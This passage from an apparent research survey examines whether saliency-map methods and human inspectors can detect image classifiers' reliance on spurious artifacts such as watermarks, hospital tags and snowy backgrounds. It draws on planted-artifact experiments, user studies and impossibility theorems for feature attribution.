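Integrated Gradients reversed largely because its baseline was zero, which is also why it missed the black mark in the linear example. A watermark pixel with a value of 0.9 becomes 0.1 in the reversed encoding, so if the gradient stays the same size, the pixel's score falls to one ninth of its original value. Gradient SHAP used the same zero baseline. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that LRP-ε equals the gradient multiplied by the input in ReLU networks without bias terms.

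These methods therefore missed the watermark with the reversed encoding, although the confounded networks relied on it, and highlighted it with the usual encoding for networks that had no reason to use it. A different baseline, such as the average image, could change this, so the reversal is stronger evidence about zero baselines than about SHAP in general.

A second study tested a change that has no edges. The researchers took 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles and described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on these pictures had an AUROC of 0.97 on similar pictures and 0.64 when lightness no longer indicated the class.

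A dark picture was as good a clue as a bright one, so a method that tracked what the networks had learned should have given lightness more importance in both. Four of the five methods gave it more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones for all three training sets. Deconvolution responded to both bright and dark pictures, and only for the confounded networks, as it should have, but it showed no such advantage with the watermark.

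Visible contrast may also have raised saliency maps' scores in other experiments. SHAP's very good score on the hospital tag in the chest X-rays may partly reflect how easy the tag is to see. Clark and colleagues warn that tests with planted artifacts can overrate a method if the artifact stands out visually, and they recommend artifacts that blend into the picture.

### How strong the evidence is

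Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps depend mainly on low-level properties of the test image and are little influenced by what the network has learned. The first claim is well supported for the methods they tested, but whether the second holds depends on how one measures that influence.

The 3% figure comes from an analysis that mixes watermarked and unmarked pictures. The large difference between those two groups dominates the variance, and the unmarked pictures have no watermark to highlight. In a rough calculation for the watermarked pictures alone, based on the published averages and standard errors, the difference between confounded and balanced training explains about 10 to 20% of the variance for four of the five methods. For the fifth, deconvolution, it explains almost none of the variance for cats and more than a quarter for dogs.

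All five methods gave the watermark more importance for the confounded networks than for the balanced ones, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁶. Those p-values are weaker evidence than they look, because the analysis used 1,440 test pictures but only five networks from each training set, all from one split of the data. It also averaged each picture's score over the five networks, so a team with a single network would see more random variation and have more trouble noticing the difference.

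The watermark was also only a moderately useful clue. A model using it alone would be right 80% of the time, while the clean networks reached an AUROC of 0.90 from the animals alone. The confounded networks could benefit from using both, so even perfect maps would have differed less than in an experiment that forced the network to use the watermark. Combining the random labels of Zhou and colleagues with a balanced control would give a much sharper contrast.

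The researchers also measured unsigned scores. The earlier randomization test showed that the sign of an Integrated Gradients score can reveal a change in the network that its size does not show. A signed map might therefore distinguish a confounded network, where the watermark should count towards "dog", from a balanced one, where there is no reason for it to favor either class. The unsigned result still applies to a common way of reading maps, because many displays show only the size of each score.

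The experiment also left out the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, the two methods that did best when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the networks. Three of the five methods it did include multiply by the pixel's value or do something close to it, so they were already likely to reproduce the picture. The researchers tested only one standard network design so that they could focus on the attribution methods, and they argue that better results on another network would give users little guidance without a theory to explain them. But a team that uses a different network still needs to know whether the maps work on it.

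### Tuning the method first

LRP has many settings, and its developers could object that the default ones were a poor choice. In 2023, Pahde and colleagues, including several early LRP researchers, proposed choosing the settings by a systematic search. They also recommended restructuring the network before applying LRP, because some common components such as batch normalization interfere with its rules. The watermark networks used batch normalization, so restructuring them could change their LRP maps.

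Clark and colleagues reply that they deliberately did not tune the settings, because tuning requires images on which someone has already outlined the right answer, and those outlines are usually unavailable in real applications. They add that a method tuned to highlight what an annotator expects will be biased when used to find something the annotator doesn't know about. For example, tuning LRP until it reliably highlights cats may rule out the settings that would have revealed a watermark.

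This is a good reply when the goal is to discover an unknown shortcut. It is weaker when the goal is to confirm a suspected one, since a team could plant its own artifact, find settings that highlight it, and keep those settings for the real model. The team would have to search using a balanced network as well as a confounded one, or the search would favor settings that highlight every watermark, whether or not the network uses it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* likewise scores false alarms separately from successful detections.

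### Choosing a model for comparison

The watermark experiment suggests that comparing a model's saliency maps with those of a clean model can be misleading. The clean networks highlighted the watermark more than the confounded ones did, so a team that used them as the control for a confounded model would wrongly conclude that its model did not rely on the watermark.

A balanced model is a fairer control, because its training data included the watermark but did not associate it with any class. To make one, a team can paste the watermark onto randomly chosen training pictures from every class, as Anders and colleagues did for their ImageNet artifacts. The expected difference is small, at best 1.94 versus 1.62 in the table above, so the team should train several copies and compare them over many pictures.

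However, a team that can paste the watermark onto training pictures can also paste it onto test pictures and see whether the model's predictions change. This intervention test measures reliance directly, without training anything. For a known watermark, a comparison model is therefore mainly useful for checking whether the saliency method can be trusted.

A team that doesn't know what the artifact is can't deliberately build a balanced model. It could train a second network on pictures of the same classes from another source, but those pictures probably wouldn't contain the watermark. The second network would then be a clean model, which is the easiest control to obtain but also the one that behaved worst.

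Running an edge detector takes almost no compute and requires no knowledge of the artifact. If a corner is bright on the saliency map and equally bright on the edge map, the saliency map adds little reason for suspicion. The model may still rely on something with sharp edges, but the comparison helps an inspector avoid reading too much into a saliency map that mostly traces the image's edges.

### Better-looking maps and better models

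People also use saliency maps to judge whether a model will work on new data. A pneumonia classifier whose map highlights the lungs seems more trustworthy than one whose map highlights a shoulder. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) expected this approach to work but came to doubt it in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*.

The first experiment used artificial pictures in which a classifier had to tell one cross from two. In the training pictures, the position of a small box in one of the bottom corners also indicated the answer, but the box switched corners in the test pictures. An ordinary ResNet-18 relied on the box completely and had an AUROC of 0 on the test pictures.

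They trained another network on copies with all the pixels shuffled except those around the crosses. This network never saw an intact box and did well on the test pictures, but its Integrated Gradients maps still marked the box as important. This looks like the same kind of false alarm that the clean watermark networks produced. The other training methods moved attribution away from the box, and networks with better maps generally performed better on these artificial pictures.

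The relationship disappeared on real X-rays. In one experiment, the task was to detect pneumonia, and radiologists had drawn boxes around the affected areas. X-rays can pass through the chest from front to back or back to front, and the two views look different. The researchers arranged the training data so that 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one view, and took them from the opposite view in the test data.

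They then tried five ways of making the network ignore everything outside the boxes. One again shuffled the outside pixels. ActDiff gave the network both the intact and the shuffled X-ray and penalized differences between its internal representations of them. An adversarial method also aimed to make the two representations similar, using a second network trained to tell them apart. GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons instead penalized large gradients outside the boxes, so they acted directly on the saliency map.

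To score each map, the researchers selected its brightest pixels, taking as many as the radiologists' boxes contained. They divided the area these pixels shared with the boxes by the total area covered by either. A score of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Training method | AUROC on the opposite view | Overlap with the radiologists' boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Shuffled pixels outside the boxes | 0.56 | 0.05 |
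| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Adversarial | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.21 | 0.13 |

ActDiff is the most informative case because it raised the AUROC from 0.20, far worse than guessing, to 0.68, while the overlap barely changed. The network trained on shuffled pixels also improved even though its maps got worse, but its results varied widely between training runs (standard deviation 0.16).

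The maps may still have been right about the networks. The boxes mark where a radiologist would look, which may not be the area a network uses. The view of an X-ray affects how the lungs appear as well as the shoulders, so a network could recognize the view from the area inside the boxes. A faithful map of that network would match the boxes closely.

The maps were still somewhat informative. When the researchers trained ordinary networks on data without the link between view and disease, the AUROC was 0.76 and the overlap was 0.26, twice the overlap with the link. The average map for networks trained with the link also showed more importance on the shoulders and abdomen than the average map for those trained without it. Someone who had both maps might have suspected a problem, but a hospital would normally have only one.

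The overlap was least useful for deciding whether an attempt to remove the shortcut had worked. The GradMask networks had the best maps of the six kinds of network in the table, but they ranked unfamiliar patients no better than chance.

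## What people find when they are not told what to look for

Most of the experiments so far used a computer to score saliency maps against the known position of an artifact, but a person inspecting an unfamiliar model doesn't know that position.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Julius Adebayo, Michael Muelly, Hal Abelson and Been Kim tested whether explanations of a network's predictions would alert users to a spurious correlation they didn't know about. Their example is an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. They compared the explanations for networks that did and did not rely on an artifact, and then asked 200 people to judge models.

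### Maps of tagged pictures

The networks sorted X-rays of children's hands into five age groups, X-rays of knees into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of dogs into ten breeds. In each collection, the researchers tied an artifact to one class, which for the hands was the pre-puberty class. The artifact was a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

They confirmed reliance with an intervention test. For the hands, they took X-rays that had no tag and that the network did not classify as pre-puberty, added the tag, and calculated

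spurious score = share of these X-rays that the network now classifies as pre-puberty

A network counted as reliant if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three artifacts. The normal networks therefore rarely changed their answer when the tag appeared, although the tag may still have shifted their confidence.

The researchers computed maps with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. They compared the maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical images. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

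Their known-signal detection score measures how closely a saliency map matches an ideal map that highlights only the artifact. The saliency map comes from a network that relies on the artifact, applied to a picture that contains it, and a higher score is better. Their cause-for-concern score measures how similar that network's map is to a normal network's map when both are given the same picture without the artifact. A high score is bad because a user would see nothing unusual in the map.

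The false alarm measure also compares a reliant network with a normal one, but on a marked picture. A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal map. High values are bad on both measures because a normal network's map should not highlight the artifact.

These are the results for the tag. Each cell gives the values for hands, knees and dogs, in that order.

| Method | Known-signal detection | False alarm, compared with the ideal map | False alarm, compared with the reliant network | Cause for concern |
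|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65, 0.51, 0.71 | 0.56, 0.42, 0.76 | 0.51, 0.46, 0.59 | 0.37, 0.32, 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.49, 0.76 | 0.53, 0.48, 0.73 | 0.55, 0.47, 0.64 | 0.39, 0.33, 0.41 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67, 0.47, 0.79 | 0.46, 0.41, 0.77 | 0.53, 0.45, 0.68 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.39 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81, 0.76, 0.88 | 0.61, 0.63, 0.81 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.73 | 0.75, 0.66, 0.64 |

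The researchers conclude that the maps can reveal a visible artifact if the user knows about it. However, the scores for detecting a known signal are much less encouraging when compared with the false alarms. For dogs, the plain gradient map of a normal network was closer to the ideal map (0.76) than that of a reliant network (0.71). For knees, SmoothGrad scored 0.49 for reliant networks and 0.48 for normal ones. Most methods showed a sizable gap between reliant and normal networks only for hands, up to 0.21 for Integrated Gradients. Clark and colleagues found the same problem of false alarms with their translucent logo.

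Some of the similarity may have nothing to do with the tag, because the ideal map is dark everywhere else and any mostly dark map will resemble it to some extent. The researchers justify their scale by noting that unrelated natural images have an SSIM below 0.005, but two saliency maps may share far more empty space than two photographs do. The difference in SSIM between networks that rely on the tag and normal networks is therefore more informative than either value alone.

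The maps did much worse on the blurred background. Known-signal detection was between 0.13 and 0.35 for every method and collection, so the maps would not even have helped to confirm a suspected blur. But an appendix table gives 0.49 to 0.92 for blurred hand X-rays on what appears to be the same comparison, so the size of this failure is uncertain.

### Maps of pictures without the tag

The researchers also conclude that the maps do not reveal the problem when the user doesn't know about the tag and has only untagged pictures. The cause for concern values support this for guided backpropagation, at 0.64 to 0.75, but don't obviously support it for the other three methods. Seven of the nine values for those methods are between 0.32 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale, and the other two are 0.41 and 0.42. With these methods, the reliant networks' maps therefore looked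 quite different from the normal networks' maps, even with no tag in the picture.

The conclusion may still be right, because the engineer has only one network. Suppose a normal network's map highlights the finger joints, while the map from a network that relies on a hospital tag highlights part of the wrist and some scattered spots on the same hand. Anyone who saw both maps would notice the difference, but the engineer sees only the second, and gradient maps are often speckled anyway. A radiologist might wonder why the finger joints are dark, but nothing in the map would suggest the tag as the reason.

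It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the tag, since two normal networks with different random starting weights may produce dissimilar maps. The researchers trained five networks of each kind, so they could have compared the maps from the normal ones. If those maps also had a similarity of about 0.37, we could learn nothing about the tag from the low cause-for-concern values. If their similarity was 0.8, the other networks' maps would contain a trace of the shortcut, which software might detect even if people could not.

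*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation do this. But a measurable difference between two models' explanations helps an engineer only if she has both models or can recognize the difference by looking at one model's explanations.

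The cause for concern measure is also based on the assumption that people who don't know about a tag have no tagged pictures. But a test set from the same hospital would contain tagged X-rays, so an engineer who has never heard of the tag could still see it on their maps, just as Bach and colleagues saw the horse tag.

Adebayo, Muelly, Abelson and Kim acknowledge in an appendix that a user can detect an artifact by two routes. The user can see the map highlight the artifact in a marked picture, or notice something wrong with the map of an unmarked picture. In both cases, the map must explain the class that the artifact indicates. To confirm a suspected artifact, they recommend computing maps for that class on pictures that contain the artifact. Cause for concern measures only the second route, which is harder.

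### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

In the user study, 200 participants judged models that classify dog breeds. The researchers randomly assigned the participants to two groups and warned only one about possible artifacts. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

The study tested one saliency method, SmoothGrad, and two other kinds of explanation, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept, such as hospital tags, that the user defines with example pictures. Influence functions rank the training pictures by how much each one affected a prediction. In the control condition, participants saw only the model's predictions.

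The table gives the median ratings. An asterisk marks an explanation whose average rating differed from the control condition's by a statistically significant amount.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Reliant model, no warning | Reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influence functions | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
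| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The researchers conclude that no explanation method was effective without a warning, because participants did not clearly reject the model that relied on a spurious correlation. Among participants who were warned, only those who used TCAV rejected that model.

SmoothGrad did seem to have some effect when people were not warned. The reliant model's median rating was 4 in the control condition and 3 with SmoothGrad, while the normal model's was 4 in both. Influence functions lowered the reliant model's rating by the same amount, but they also lowered the normal model's, so they may simply have made people more cautious.

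A one-point difference is weak evidence. Participants who received a warning but no explanation gave the normal model a median of 3 and the reliant model a median of 4, the reverse of the expected order. If that happened by chance, the one-point drop with SmoothGrad could partly be chance too. The asterisks don't resolve this because they mark comparisons between explanations and the control condition, not between reliant and normal models.

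Surprisingly, the warning did not help people who used SmoothGrad, who rated the reliant model 3 with or without it. It may have helped people who used TCAV more because TCAV gives the artifact a name and a score. Someone who has heard that a model may use a tag can look up the score for "tag", but with SmoothGrad they must judge whether a patch on the map is bright enough to worry about. TCAV would not help people discover an unknown tag, since it tests only the concepts that someone thinks of. The researchers found that a model's reliance on a tag did not show up in its scores for other concepts.

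Of the 200 participants, 51 were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 99 had limited or no familiarity with machine learning. Separate ratings for these groups would help, because an engineer at a hospital is probably more like the first group than the second.

Ratings also measure discovery only indirectly, because someone who noticed the artifact and thought it harmless might give the same 4 as someone who never noticed it. Asking people what they think the model is using would distinguish these two cases.

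### Snow behind the wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues asked the same question in an earlier experiment and got much better results. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first looked at ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw LIME maps for the same ten pictures and answered the questions again.

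Before seeing the maps, 12 of the 27 students mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature, and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned it and 3 trusted the classifier. The students noticed this without being told about the snow.

The discovery was easy, however, because the two mistakes nearly reveal the answer, which is probably why so many students thought of snow without any maps. The study also had no control group that looked at the ten pictures a second time without maps. Some of the students who changed their answer might have noticed the snow anyway, especially after the researchers had asked them how the classifier worked.

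In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues repeated the wolf and husky task on 242 online workers, with control groups. In each of three sessions, participants studied five pictures with the model's answers and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new pictures without maps. The model was wrong about half of the pictures, so someone who only recognized the animals would score about 50%.

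They measured the usefulness of a method as

Utility = participants' accuracy after training with maps / accuracy after training without maps

and combined the values from the three sessions. One control group saw no maps. Another saw maps of what tends to attract the human eye, which had no connection to the model.

| Maps during training | Accuracy in the last session | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 1 |
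| What attracts the eye | 61.4% | 0.95 |
| Gradient × input | 67.9% | 1.06 |
| Plain gradient | 73.3% | 1.06 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2% | 1.15 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 1.20 |
| Occlusion | 78.1% | 1.22 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 1.34 |

Participants did significantly better with Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad maps than with no maps. This is the strongest evidence that saliency maps can help people discover a shortcut nobody has told them about. The group with irrelevant maps rules out the possibility that any colorful picture would make people pay more attention. Because participants had to predict new answers, liking the explanation was not enough to succeed.

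But participants also had a lot of help. In a similar task with foxes in the same paper, the researchers told participants that the AI makes mistakes and asked them to work out what determines its answers. Participants also practiced using maps to infer a model's rule, and the researchers excluded anyone who got any of the five test pictures wrong. The results therefore describe people who could already read a saliency map and knew that there was a rule to find.

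The ranking of methods may also depend on the size of the feature. Colin and colleagues suggest that plain gradient maps break up a large area, such as a snowy background, into scattered specks, while coarse methods show it as one region. When the task was to tell two plant families apart by fine leaf details, the plain gradient was among the best methods, and Grad-CAM and occlusion were not significantly better than no maps. A small watermark may be more like these leaf details than like a snowy background.

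In the fox task, participants had to predict how a network trained on ImageNet would label red foxes and kit foxes, and no method helped. The researchers suggest that maps show which parts of an image a network uses, but not which properties of those parts. If a map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the reader still doesn't know which property of the ears affects the label. This ambiguity is less of a problem when the map highlights a legible logo.

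They also compared Utility with a common automatic test that removes the pixels a map ranks highest and measures how much the model's score drops. Methods that did well on this test were not more useful to people, and may have been slightly less useful. A team choosing a saliency method for human inspectors therefore can't rely on this test alone.

### Captions and backgrounds

People can misread saliency maps even when they know about an artifact in advance. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced TCAV, Been Kim and colleagues wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each with a different amount of noise in the captions. With no noise, every cab had the caption "cab". With 30% noise, each picture had a 30% chance of getting a random word instead, and with 100% noise the captions were useless.

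To estimate what the networks used, the researchers tested them on pictures without captions. They took accuracy that stayed high as a sign that a network relied mainly on the picture. All four networks used the picture more than the caption for cabs, but the result for cucumbers depended on the network.

Fifty online workers then saw maps from the networks with 0% and 100% noise. Each worker saw four pictures with their maps for each class and each of two methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Workers rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network, each on a ten-point scale, and how confident they were.

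The workers identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Fifty workers did six tasks each, and even if all 300 judgments were independent, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, so the result is indistinguishable from guessing. The workers were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one method led them to the right answer, the other did not.

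The cab pictures are the most relevant case for watermarks. Workers thought the caption mattered more than the cab for the network trained without noise, but they saw no clear difference between the two for the network trained on useless captions. A caption is sharp, high-contrast text, so maps may have highlighted it whether or not the network needed it. People looking for an artifact may find such a false alarm especially convincing.

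The task was harder than detecting a shortcut, though, because the network trained without noise might have used both the cab and the caption, and workers had to decide which mattered more. Testing the network on pictures without captions showed that the cab was sufficient, but not that the network ignored a caption when there was one. Putting the caption "cucumber" on a picture of a cab would have been a better test.

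Backgrounds were easier for people to judge. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated whether the company should sell the model. Some models were normal, and others had defects such as wrong training labels or a reliance on the background.

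| Method | Median rating of the normal model | Median rating of the model that relied on the background |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people judged models mainly by their predictions, but the maps seem to have worked better than this suggests for the model that relied on the background. Most participants said that the map did not highlight what they expected, and two of the three methods lowered the median by two points. Still, as Adebayo and colleagues emphasize, participants did not convincingly reject this model, and some still recommended it. Their conclusion clearly holds for other defects, such as wrong training labels, where participants rejected the models because of their visibly wrong answers.

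The researchers add that participants may have relied on predictions because they already knew something about dogs. People might pay more attention to maps of X-rays, which most of them can't classify, but they would also have less idea of what a sensible map looks like.

### Why the results differ

These experiments differ in too many ways for any single factor to explain the results, but the most important difference is probably which pictures people saw. In the study by Ribeiro and colleagues, two of the ten pictures were exceptions to the link between snow and wolves, and in that by Colin and colleagues, half of the model's answers were wrong. Such pictures are rare in a real test set, so a random set of ten may well include none.

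This may also explain why participants who saw no maps did fairly well in both snow experiments. The maps helped somewhat, but the unusual pictures had already revealed part of the rule. A team that wants the same advantage could collect pictures from other sources or show inspectors the model's mistakes first. This can fail, though. With the Google PAIR cats, most maps of misclassified, unmarked cats left the watermark's usual corner dark.

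The size and familiarity of the artifact also matter. Snow and bamboo fill much of a picture, and people know that neither is part of an animal. A hospital tag is small, and a caption that names the object can look like a reasonable cue for a model to use. A blurred background is large, but the saliency maps themselves did badly on it, so more skilled readers would not have solved the problem.

The experiments also asked different questions. Some asked participants how a classifier works or had them predict its answers, which requires looking for a rule. Others asked whether a company should deploy or sell a model, which participants can answer from the predictions alone. Questions about deployment or sale are closer to what happens in practice, which may be why the studies that asked them had less encouraging results.

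Prior knowledge had a less consistent effect. The students discovered the snow without a warning, while the caption workers knew exactly what to compare and still did no better than chance. A warning can direct people's attention but can't correct the map, so it helps most when the map distinguishes models that rely on the artifact from those that don't.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* describes a study where the choice of map mattered even though the participants knew about the artifact. The 125 participants, 25 for each of five methods, judged whether a black border around a picture had influenced a model's prediction. LRP and Grad-CAM maps visibly shifted towards the border when it had a strong effect. The border was harder to see on SHAP maps because the software had divided it into many superpixels, and hiding a few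 of them might not change the prediction much. Participants were right most often with the method the paper proposes, which breaks a map down by the concepts a network has learned.

Other kinds of explanation have had trouble too. Colin and colleagues cite an experiment in which Sixt and colleagues gave people synthetic pictures with known biases. Neither explanations based on concepts nor those based on altered pictures helped people identify the biases better than no explanation. According to the paper on unknown spurious correlations, a large user study by Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found saliency maps no more effective than showing people the most similar training pictures. A team that has the training data could try showing similar pictures first, since a logo repeated across them would be hard to overlook.

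### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Some recent user studies are large but don't test whether people notice spurious correlations. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated whether gradient maps gave enough information and whether they trusted the model's classification. Greater trust in a map is desirable only if the model deserves it. None of the models had a planted shortcut, so the ratings can't show whether anyone would notice a model that didn't deserve trust.

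In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants looked at maps of pictures that contained at least two objects. They had to work out which object the text prompt behind each map referred to, without knowing the prompt. This tests whether people can read a map when the right answer is an ordinary object in the picture, but noticing that a model uses something it shouldn't requires a further step.

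*DEXTER* (2025) comes closer, because its researchers trained a classifier with and without a gender bias. They asked 100 online workers to rate how well automatically written reports reflected the presence or absence of the bias. But the workers judged text instead of saliency maps, and they learned from the question that bias was the issue.

A direct test of whether saliency maps help people discover a watermark would start with a network that relies on one according to an intervention test. Participants would see random pictures from the network's test set and answer an open question about what the network uses. One group would see only the pictures, a second would also see the network's maps, and a third would see the pictures with maps from a balanced network. If the second and third groups named the watermark equally often, the maps would draw attention to the watermark without showing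 whether the network relied on it.

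## What theory says a saliency map can establish

A saliency map can mislead someone about a watermark because of the network, the method's settings or the person reading the map. Some failures, however, follow from how a method computes its scores, and researchers have proved this for several of the methods in the experiments above. A proof covers every network that meets its assumptions, including untested ones, but those assumptions do not always fit the question that someone looking for a watermark is asking.

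### Different models with the same scores

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what someone can learn about a model from its attributions alone. One of its examples is whether a model uses a watermark on an X-ray to predict disease. The main theorem applies to attribution methods with two properties.

One property a saliency method can have is completeness, which Integrated Gradients satisfies. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output f(x) for an input x and its output for the baseline. If the baseline is a set of inputs, as in SHAP, the scores add up to the difference between f(x) and the average output over the set.

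The other is linearity, which means the method treats features separately whenever the model does. If the model is a sum of functions of single features, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, then the score of feature j depends only on fⱼ, xⱼ and the baseline for that feature. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties, and many people regard this as a reason to trust them.

A model whose only input is one watermark pixel is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the pixel's brightness is 0.8 and the baseline is black, or 0. Completeness then fixes the pixel's score at f(0.8) − f(0). The table gives the outputs of three invented models at four brightness levels, and each model's output is linear between those levels.

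| Model | f(0) | f(0.6) | f(0.8) | f(1) | Pixel's score | Effect of a small change to the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| B | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Large |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Large |

The pixel has the same score in models A and C, but C responds to small changes in the pixel and A does not. Model B also responds to such changes, although the pixel's score there is zero. The problem extends to whole images because, by linearity, adding functions of other pixels to the model doesn't change this pixel's score.

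Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is always possible. For any behavior near the image and any score, some model has both. Suppose someone must decide from the attributions whether a model is sensitive to a feature. Let sensitivity be the probability of recognizing a sensitive model and specificity the probability of recognizing an insensitive one, each for the model where the decision rule does worst. Then

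sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat the coin.

The theorem assumes that the possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces, like those in the table. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions. The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about.

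The assumption about the baseline matters for watermarks because removing one can mean setting its pixels to their baseline values. Turning the pixel black lowers the outputs of the three models by 1, 0 and 1, which equal their scores. More generally, if a model is a sum of separate functions of each pixel and the baseline is the same picture without the watermark, the watermark's total score equals the result of the intervention test.

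Real networks are not sums of this kind. Suppose a model's score for "cat" is max(a, w), where a is 1 if the picture has a cat and w is 1 if it has a watermark. For a picture with both, SHAP with a baseline of zero gives the watermark a score of 0.5. Removing the watermark leaves the model's score at 1, because the cat alone is enough, while adding it to a picture of a dog raises the score from 0 to 1. SHAP averages these two effects, so its score differs from the result of either test.

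### How far the theorem applies to trained networks

The proof uses models that, near the image in question, respond to a single feature and ignore everything else. Image classifiers do not behave this way. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that structure from the training data or the learning algorithm might help attribution methods in practice. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for every network, but a method could still work well on most of the networks people train.

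They offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is not rare. One is a proof about the functions f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is fixed and a is drawn at random from a normal distribution. At x = 1, with a suitable baseline, the attribution has the opposite sign from the slope for between 25% and 50% of these functions. Someone who took a positive score to mean that increasing the feature would increase the output would often be wrong.

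The other evidence comes from an experiment on trained convolutional networks, ten for each of three collections of small images, including CIFAR-10. Single pixels were changed by up to 10% of their range in either direction to test whether the attributions identified the pixels that affected the output most. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing.

This experiment is weak evidence about watermarks. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did about as badly on the images even though the theorem doesn't apply to them, so completeness and linearity can't fully explain the results. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient does detect sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. A network's output may depend little on any one pixel of a watermark but strongly on all of them together. The experiments with planted artifacts test watermark detection more directly,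 and in them SHAP highlighted a hospital tag very well. The theorem is still a reason not to assume that SHAP will work on another network.

### Why asking the model directly is different

Models A and C share a score, but changing the pixel from 0.8 to 1 distinguishes them, because A's output stays at 1 while C's rises to 2. The theorem limits what people can infer from attributions, but not what they can learn by running the model on altered images.

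Bilodeau and colleagues show how many runs a blind search would need. They assume that the output can't change faster than some rate L as the feature changes. A tester makes n random changes of size up to δ to one feature, looking for an effect of at least ε. The test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For a ten-pixel watermark, a sensitivity above 90% would take an estimated 20,000 runs. A blind search for a watermark that covers 2,000 pixels is therefore infeasible.

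Someone who already has the watermark can test whether the model's output depends on it with only two runs per image, one with the watermark and one without. If the watermark is unknown, a saliency map could still help someone decide which queries to try, as it did with the horse tag, though without a guarantee.

### Methods that redraw the picture

Guided backpropagation and deconvolution are not complete, so this theorem doesn't apply to them. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) traces a different weakness in these methods to how they pass signals back through ReLU units.

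The proof concerns a small convolutional network with random weights. Each filter responds to small patches of the image, a ReLU removes negative responses, and a final layer takes a weighted sum of the rest, with positive and negative weights. Each method makes its map by adding up copies of the filters at each position, but the methods differ in which copies they include.

A random filter is active on an image patch when the two, as vectors, point in roughly the same direction. The average of the active filters is therefore a scaled copy of the patch. A method that averages the active filters at every position reconstructs the image, even though the network has learned nothing.

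| Method | Only active filters? | Only positive weights? | Map for a random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Yes | No | Noise |
| Deconvolution | No | Yes | Noise |
| Deconvolution, network with max-pooling | Mostly | Yes | The picture, with added texture |
| Guided backpropagation | Yes | Yes | The picture |

The plain gradient produces noise because positive and negative weights cancel. Deconvolution includes inactive filters, which also cancel the copy of the patch. Max-pooling changes this because it passes on only the largest of several neighboring responses, which usually comes from an active filter.

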